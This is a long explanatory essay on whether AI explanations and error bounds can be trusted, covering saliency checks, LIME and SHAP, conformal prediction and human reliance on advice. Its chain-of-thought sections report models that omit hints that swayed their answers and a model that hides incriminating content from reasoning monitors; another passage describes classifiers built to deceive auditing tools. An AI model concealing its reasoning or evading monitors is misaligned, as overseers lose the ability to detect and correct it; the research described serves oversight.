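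Some outside scrutiny already exists. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for open models, so other researchers can test the method. But they can't repeat the inspection of Claude without access to its activations.

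Users could also ask inspectors to show that they can find known faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited clinical prediction models, some with planted flaws. In the main test, it could submit patient data and see the predictions but not the weights. The researchers also took care that error messages wouldn't reveal the flaws. Because some models had no planted flaws, false alarms can be counted as well as misses.

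A clinic could reasonably ask for those two figures before relying on an inspector's approval. It would also need to know which version of the tool the inspector examined and what kinds of faults the inspection could detect. The engineer could use the full report to decide what to monitor, and the dermatologist would need a list of known weaknesses. The assistant would need only the resulting instructions, such as wiping off pen marks before taking a photograph.

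## Whether explanations describe what the system did

A heat map that highlights a mole's irregular border looks convincing whether or not the network used the border. Rudin and supporters of fitted explanations disagree about how faithful such explanations are. Rudin considers them too unreliable for serious decisions, while the supporters think many are good enough.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the true reasons for a large network's outputs, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Each test has its own assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

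### Scrambling the network

If an engineer replaces everything a network has learned with random numbers, a heat map that explains the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by scrambling the layers of several image networks one after another, from the output backwards. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. The plain gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, passed the test, and so did GradCAM.

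The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits.

Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A map that outlines a bird seems right because people would look at the bird too. With another method, *integrated gradients*, the bird remained visible even after the researchers scrambled several layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the originals almost at once, and a dermatologist looking at the picture could easily miss that.

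Whether a method passes the test depends partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's maps are correct, because a map can change with the network and still be wrong.

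### Deleting what the explanation names

Another test is to hide the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when other features are hidden. But a photograph with a grey patch over the mole's border is unlike anything in the training data. If the melanoma probability drops, the network may have relied on the border, or the patch itself may have changed the output.

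To address this, Madsen and colleagues require an explanation's scores to predict the effect of removing each feature, and the model's training to include such removals. This makes the test fairer, but it mainly helps companies building a new model.

LIME and SHAP have the same weakness, since they also learn about a model by feeding it altered copies of a case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company could exploit it. The researchers built classifiers that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race, but ignored race when an input looked like an altered copy. LIME then ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP did so for 84% of them, or 67% with two irrelevant features as decoys.

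This deception was deliberate, so it doesn't show that LIME and SHAP fail this badly on a model that wasn't built to fool them. The result matters most to regulators and buyers who might accept an explanation that shows no bias as proof that a model is fair. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Auditors who submit altered cases by hand should also make sure each one could pass for a real record.

### When methods disagree

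An engineer can also run several explanation methods on one case and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Nearly all of them saw no point in comparing the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They compared the top features, their order and their direction instead, and Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these comparisons. Suppose one method's top three features for a mole are border, colour and diameter, and another's are border, hair and colour. The lists share two of their three features, so their *feature agreement* is 67%. Only border is in the same position in both, so their *rank agreement*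 is 33%.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10% on the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions on photographs divided into regions. But when integrated gradients and another method, SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels, their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

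In another study, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For example, a feature's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing that feature because they measure different things. The practical problem is that the dermatologist can't tell which of them a bar chart labelled "importance" shows.

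### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the output, although a dermatologist might reasonably assume that it makes no difference. Suppose two tools use only a mole's diameter, and half of the comparison patients have 5 mm moles and half 7 mm.

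| Diameter | Tool A's melanoma probability | Tool B's melanoma probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 20% | 40% |
| 6 mm | 40% | 40% |
| 7 mm | 60% | 40% |

When a tool has only one input, the SHAP value is the output for this patient minus the average output for the comparison patients. For a 6 mm mole, that is 40% − 40% = 0 for both tools. Yet one more millimetre would raise Tool A's output by 20 percentage points and leave Tool B's unchanged.

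The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would have had on its own. The theorem also assumes that features can vary continuously, that some comparison cases lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could take many different shapes, as neural networks can.

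Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the case in question, some model has both. Now consider any rule that uses the attribution alone to decide whether a model is sensitive to diameter. Let its sensitivity be its guaranteed chance of recognising a model that is, and its specificity its guaranteed chance of clearing one that isn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

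sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5, so the rule can't guarantee anything better.

The guarantee has to cover every possible model, including strange ones that training might never produce. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, the methods give the right answer. The experiments therefore also covered ordinary networks, ten for each of eight datasets, with the true answers found by slightly changing each feature and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

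They propose deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. If the output can't jump abruptly, their formula implies that five runs would give a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature moves the output by more than 1%. For ten features changing together, they estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed. An engineer could easily run that many for one pen mark, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

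### Partial repairs

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a further limit, which arises when features are correlated, as border and colour might be in skin lesions. Two equally accurate networks can then rely on different features, and no single ranking can be true of both networks and still place one feature above the other. Averaging over many retrained networks makes the ranking stable, but the average describes the whole group, while the clinic uses only one of them.

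*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. The skin tool might therefore score "border and colour" together, which would give the dermatologist less detail but might give a more accurate explanation.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that certifies how stable an explanation is, whichever attribution method produced it. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that an explanation describes what the model did, since an edge detector is also stable and doesn't use the model at all. None of these fixes makes a single list of feature scores reliable for every question a user might ask.

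### Hints that models don't mention

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may not show how they reached the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that text suggesting an answer could change a model's choice without being mentioned in its reasoning, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. Researchers have since turned this into a standard test, in which they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, a faithful explanation should mention the professor.

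*CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model had answered correctly, so the hint is the most likely reason for any changed answer. If hints change 50 of 200 correct answers, and 15 of the 50 explanations mention the hint's influence, the score is 30%. It excludes the 150 questions where the answer didn't change.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. The rate at which the models disclosed the hint was often below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports their conclusion that reading the chain of thought can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

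Newer scores vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, at 74.8%, but its questions, hints and scoring differ from those in the earlier work. It also finds that models acknowledge hints more in their reasoning than in their answers, which are all that clinic staff would normally see. Larger models don't necessarily disclose hints more often. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports a comparison of twelve open models in which training method and model family predicted disclosure better than size did.

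*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false ones. On three small models, the test labelled at least 80% of the accounts unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the flagged cases, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases even though it never mentioned the hint.

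The researchers also gave the models several attempts at each question. With the professor hint, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. But users normally see one attempt, and a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts at each question would reach about the same figure. Extra attempts hardly helped when the researchers hid the hint in formatting or marked the answer with black squares.

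Models may have to reveal more of their reasoning when they need to write it down to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models hints that they had to work out. Unless told to conceal the hint, the models tended to work through it openly, even when they could have done so without writing it down.

### Monitoring the reasoning

Developers also read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and *monitorability* is how well this works. An incomplete account may be enough if it includes the evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI scores this by multiplying the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

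In 2025, OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that its training at the time did not materially reduce monitorability, according to *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026). But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that monitorability has fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's more detailed report calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

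OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in its evaluations. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning. This strengthens Amodei's case for inspecting a model's internals, although the tools for doing so also have a mixed record.

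### What an approximate explanation is good for

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that a patient's age led it to diagnose heart disease, an observer should be better at guessing its answer for a younger patient. They measure

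gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has reduced their errors by 30%, from 30% of answers to 21%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, models' explanations of their own answers reduced observers' errors by 11% to 37%. These explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

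Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men with four women on the other path, it swerved. The observers were other language models, and the cases were short descriptions with two possible answers, so people reading longer explanations might gain less from them.

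This is decent evidence that such explanations are informative, but whether they are informative enough depends on the task. An engineer can use LIME to form a suspicion about pen marks and test it in ten minutes, so a false lead does little harm. A dermatologist who skips a biopsy because of a false explanation could miss a cancer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as the engineer does, as one signal to use alongside other checks.

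A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that language models tend to be less certain when their reasoning is less faithful, but finds no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers.

### Who can catch a false explanation

The engineer has the best chance of telling whether an explanation describes what the system did. She can compare methods, hide features and submit altered photographs, though she needs the company's help to scramble the network. If the tool gives its explanations in words, she can follow *Walk the Talk?* (2025) and check whether they mention the concepts that most affect its answers.

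The dermatologist can spot an implausible reason, such as a diagnosis based on the ruler in the picture, but he can't tell whether the explanation is false or the network really used the ruler. The asthma rule, for example, was implausible but described its model correctly. The dermatologist is also likely to miss a false explanation that mentions an irregular border, because that's what he expects to see.

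The assistant can't judge whether the reason makes medical sense, so she usually has no way to check it and little to go on except how convincing it sounds. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations that people rated most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer were generated independently of its reasoning.

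A user could run one test without any training. If the explanation on the screen is that a pen mark raised the risk, she can wipe off the mark and take another photograph. If the risk is still similar, that would cast doubt on the explanation, but someone would have to tell her to report the result.

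## Whether error bounds hold for the case at hand

The 90% coverage of a prediction set is an average over many patients, and coverage can be much lower for some groups.

For example, nine patients in ten might belong to a group with 95% coverage, while the tenth belongs to a group with 45%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds, but the prediction set misses the true answer 55% of the time for patients in the smaller group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a method with 95% coverage on average could have 0% coverage for everyone under 25.

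In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks on a public collection of skin lesion pictures with seven diagnoses, and used 500 pictures to set the threshold for the prediction sets. Overall coverage met the target, but the sets included the right diagnosis more often than the target rate for naevi, which are common, and less often for the other six diagnoses, including melanoma.

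They also found that the sets can be uninformative when the real choice is between benign and malignant. A tool has 90% coverage if it gives only the right answer in 80% of cases, lists both answers in 10% and is wrong in 10%. It also has 90% coverage if it answers "benign or malignant" in 90% of cases and is wrong in the rest.

*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports relatively stable coverage across age, sex and type of lesion in two collections of medical images. The engineer still has to check her own tool, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests looking at the group with the lowest coverage. Low coverage in a very small group may be due to chance. Even if true coverage is 90%, a group of ten patients will show 80% or less about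 a quarter of the time.

### Why nobody can guarantee 90% for each patient

Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee that applies to them individually, but no method can usefully provide one without assumptions about the data. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version of this result, which Lei and Wasserman had proved earlier.

No two photographs are identical, so the old cases never include one exactly like the new one. The new photograph may show a naevus, as similar photographs do, or it may be an exception and show a melanoma. The old cases would look the same either way. To guarantee that its set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time, whatever that label is, a method must therefore list each of the skin tool's four labels at least 90% of the time. Its sets would then contain at least 3.6 labels on average.

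A program could meet this guarantee without looking at the photograph. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method that lists every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a tool might well have about 90% coverage for every kind of patient. Proving that it does takes an extra assumption, such as that similar photographs usually have similar diagnoses. That assumption is plausible for moles, but the guarantee then depends on it being true.

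The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly. The skin scorecard has only eight combinations of answers, so with enough records a clinic could guarantee coverage for each one. Even then, everyone with the same three answers would get the same guarantee, even if their moles looked very different.

Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee, one that would hold for every group above a certain size without anyone having to name the groups in advance. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the engineer can aim for 99% coverage overall. At most 1% of all patients then get a wrong set, and even if they all belong to the same tenth, they make up only 10% of that group. But 99% coverage usually requires much larger sets. Barber and colleagues prove that, for predictions of a number such as a fall in blood pressure, no method can do much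 better than this.

### What a guarantee for each group costs

The engineer can do better if she specifies the groups in advance, repeats the conformal ranking within each group, as she did for melanomas, and gives each group its own threshold. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for groups and for individual labels among the ways to partly get around the impossibility result.

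Every group then needs its own confirmed diagnoses. With fewer than nine cases in a group, a 90% guarantee requires listing every label. Small groups also get larger sets than they need because the threshold must be one of the observed scores. With 18 cases and a 90% target, the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives an average coverage of 18/19, or about 95%.

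Even a large collection leaves few examples per group when it is divided into many groups. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) compares a shared threshold with separate thresholds for six skin types, using 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions. Setting a threshold for every combination of skin type and condition would leave about 24 photographs for each, even if the photographs were evenly spread and none were used for training.

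A clinic would struggle far more to collect 99 cancers from patients with black skin. If these patients make up 1% of its total and 6% of their lesions are cancers, the same rate as for other patients, it would need about 165,000 referrals. Mehrtens and colleagues also note some debate about whether such data would be better used to improve the network.

Patients also belong to more than one group. For a 70-year-old woman with dark skin, the method Barber and colleagues propose would find the threshold for each of her groups and use the most cautious one. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) has a more refined method, which gives exact coverage for any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. When *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested it, the prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee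 is stronger.

None of these methods protects a group that nobody thought to list. If the tool does badly on moles photographed through a scratched lens, someone has to suspect the lens and list those photographs as a group before the methods can help.

### The luck of the calibration sample

True coverage also depends on which calibration cases the engineer happened to draw. If they are independent draws from the same population, it varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

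√(α(1 − α) ÷ (n + 2))

where α is the error target and n is the number of calibration cases. For 99 cases and a 10% target, this is √(0.09 ÷ 101), or about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases it is about 1 point, and *A Gentle Introduction* considers that enough for most purposes.

Even when coverage averages 90%, with 99 cases there is about a 46% chance that the tool's true coverage is below 90%. An engineer can cut that chance to about 6% by using the 94th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th. The sets get a little larger, but she can make a claim about the tool her clinic actually uses. I expect most buyers to assume that "90% guaranteed" already meant this.

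### When the cases change

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nobody could tell from the data alone which came first. Bellotti and Zhao describe two common ways this assumption can fail. In *selection bias*, the cases used for development differ from the ones the tool is meant for. In *population drift*, the cases change over time.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, developed a skin classifier on dermoscopy images, which clinicians take through a special magnifier, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and counts every diagnosis equally, fell from 74% to 55%. Its calibration also worsened, and its prediction sets became less efficient. In a separate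 test, the model was poor at recognising diagnoses it had never learned, so a clinic couldn't rely on it to abstain from them.

Coverage can fall when the proportion of cancers changes, even if the photographs look the same as before. Suppose the skin tool covers 92% of harmless lesions and 60% of cancers. If 6% of lesions are cancers, overall coverage is about 90%. In a specialist clinic where 40% are cancers, overall coverage would be 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 79%. Mehrtens and colleagues reduced coverage in this way by changing the mix of labels in a set of tissue images. Coverage also fell when they applied the networks to images from two new clinics, and resetting the threshold with 1,000 of the new images restored it.

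Weighted methods are meant to work without new diagnoses. They can correct for *covariate shift*, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and answers unchanged. If 20% of the original patients were over 60 but 40% of the new ones are, each original patient over 60 has their score weighted by 2, and every other original patient has theirs weighted by 0.75. The engineer then uses the weighted scores to set the threshold. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for changes of this kind.

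Weighting the old data can't help if they contain no smartphone photographs, or if a new camera makes naevi look like melanomas. It didn't help much in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which tested conformal methods on pancreatic cancer samples from a different group of patients. The target coverage was 95%, but actual coverage was about 85% with or without weighting.

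Online methods make no assumption about how the data will change. They adjust the threshold after every confirmed diagnosis:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − ε)

Here ε is the target error rate, η sets the size of the adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and a success lowers it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, so the threshold settles only when the tool misses about one case in ten.

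Because the scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that range. So after 10,000 cases the overall miss rate must be within about one percentage point of the target, however the data change. After 1,000 cases it is only guaranteed to be within ten points. The guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could all fall in one month or one group of patients. The method also needs the true diagnosis for every case, even for moles the tool clears.

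*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses such updates when a person and an AI system build the prediction set together. The dermatologist would list the diagnoses he suspects, and the software would remove unlikely ones and add any he might have missed, with separate thresholds for removing and adding. As the dermatologist learns where the software is strong, he may change what he lists. This is itself a distribution shift, so the tool can lose its guarantee.

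### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to list them all and check which ones belong in the set. Developers first need a measure of confidence, which commonly comes from one of three sources.

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it gives to each piece of text as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, which depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a model is certain that a drug is safe but could say so in five equally likely ways, each sentence has a probability of only 20%. Another measure is the model's own statement, such as "I'm 90% sure", which may have little to do with how often the model is right.

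The third source is agreement. The software runs the same question through the model ten times, groups the answers by meaning and counts the answers in the largest group. This avoids the wording problem, but it takes ten times as much computation, and a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it all ten times. Whichever source developers choose, they have to check it against questions with known answers, just as the engineer checks the skin tool's percentages.

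Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring language models encourages confident errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points, so the guessing model would score 64 − 108 = −44 and the abstaining model would still score 60. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance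 of being right is above t.

Better scoring wouldn't remove every error, because a model can only follow the rule if it can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. Buyers should also ask for both the share of questions a model answers and its error rate on those questions, because a model can make very few errors by rarely answering.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to long answers in 2024. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold.

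To set the threshold, people check the claims in a sample of old answers. For each answer, the software records the highest score given to a false claim, since a threshold just above that score would have removed every false claim in that answer. With 99 answers and a 90% target, it takes the 90th smallest of these scores, as the skin tool does. If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, at least 90% of the edited answers will contain no false claims.

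The software could also meet the guarantee by deleting everything, so the amount of text left matters just as much. And an answer can mislead even if every remaining claim is true. If the software keeps "most moles are harmless" but deletes "a bleeding mole needs urgent attention", the patient may be worse off than with no answer.

The 90% is again an average, this time over questions, so the method could do well on common conditions and badly on rare ones. Later in 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès developed a version with guarantees for chosen groups of questions. It can also lower the guarantee for a hard question to keep more of the answer. A user would then have to notice that one answer has a 90% guarantee and the next only 70%.

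### Errors over many steps

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as finding a patient's records, comparing photographs and booking an appointment. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

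Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent opens the wrong patient's file at the start, many later steps will fail too. This can raise the overall success rate, because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. With an average failure rate of 1% per step, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. A bound on single steps is therefore little help in predicting whether the task will succeed unless someone knows how the errors are related.

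Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent repaired nine in ten of its errors before they did any harm, the 37% would rise to about 90%. Asking a person for help whenever confidence is low could have a similar effect, but if 1% of steps trigger a needless request, about 63% of 100-step tasks will be interrupted at least once.

Testing whole tasks is often easier. If an agent completes 29 independent tasks without a failure, the engineer can claim at 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. She doesn't need to know how its errors are related, but the test tasks have to resemble the real ones. That resemblance is harder to arrange for an agent than for the skin tool, because an agent's early actions change the situations it faces later. For instance, a mistaken booking may leave it with a full calendar, a situation the tests didn't include.

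## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can describe a neural network faithfully without making a dermatologist better at deciding which moles to remove. To test whether explanations help, researchers compare people who decide alone, people who receive an AI system's advice, and people who receive the advice with an explanation. All three groups work on cases for which the researchers know the right answers.

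### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, two groups of dermatologists use the skin tool to decide whether to biopsy each of 100 moles, and the tool's advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (80 moles) | 68 | 76 |
| Overruled wrong advice (20 moles) | 12 | 4 |
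| Right decisions (100 moles) | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The explanation doubled over-reliance, but the dermatologists who saw it also rejected less of the tool's good advice, so both groups made 80 right decisions. A group that agreed with the tool every time would also score 80. If most of the tool's mistakes were missed cancers, the group that saw the explanation was much more dangerous to patients.

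Someone who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer without it, so many experiments record people's answers both before and after they see the advice. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

A person who values a flat at $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the advice changed their estimate, but not whether they were right to change it.

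*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance or related behaviour objectively, and found that researchers still don't agree on which measures to use. The studies tested various ways to improve reliance, including explanations. Seven reported a benefit, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

### A readable model of flat prices

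Rudin expects readable models to help people notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. The 3,800 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same flats, and everyone who had a model saw nearly the same predicted prices. Some of them also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about the flat. The shorter formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

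People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's price.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it, at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

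The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd flat. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. It also disappeared in the fourth, when a message warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. A clinic might therefore gain more from a warning such as "this lesion is on the sole of the foot" than from displaying the tool's calculation.

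These experiments used one kind of model and no experts. They also give Rudin some support, because the researchers knew from reading the model's formula which flats it would misprice. An engineer with time to study a readable model could find the same fault, even if someone pricing a dozen flats in a row doesn't.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Many earlier experiments had found that people decide better with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system that gave explanations, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such an experiment, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy,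 even if they don't understand the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do paid tasks online, and kept about 100 in each group after screening. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

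On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, higher than either alone. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, the score was 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two tasks showed no significant benefit from explanations either.

The near-identical scores hid the same pattern as the invented table. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

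The researchers also tried explanations written by a person, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so making explanations more faithful is unlikely to be enough. Even if a highlighted sentence of praise is exactly what the AI responded to, a reader who stops there can miss the complaint at the end of the review.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

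*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and keep a similar analysis up to date. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the difference between the estimates isn't good evidence that people have got worse at working with AI.

Both averages cover many kinds of assistance, not just explanations, and both are based on a demanding comparison. That comparison matters to a clinic choosing between running DERM on its own and paying a health professional for a second read. A hospital that requires a dermatologist to make every decision mainly needs to know whether the tool improves those decisions.

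### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

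They tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right about 80% of the time. Having four exits made over-reliance easier to measure than having two, because with two, someone choosing at random would agree with half of the wrong suggestions. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

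The highlighted path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a highlighted line.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing out the path as "left, up, right" and so on. These directions contained the same information but did no better than giving the exit alone. In an easier version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them followed wrong advice.

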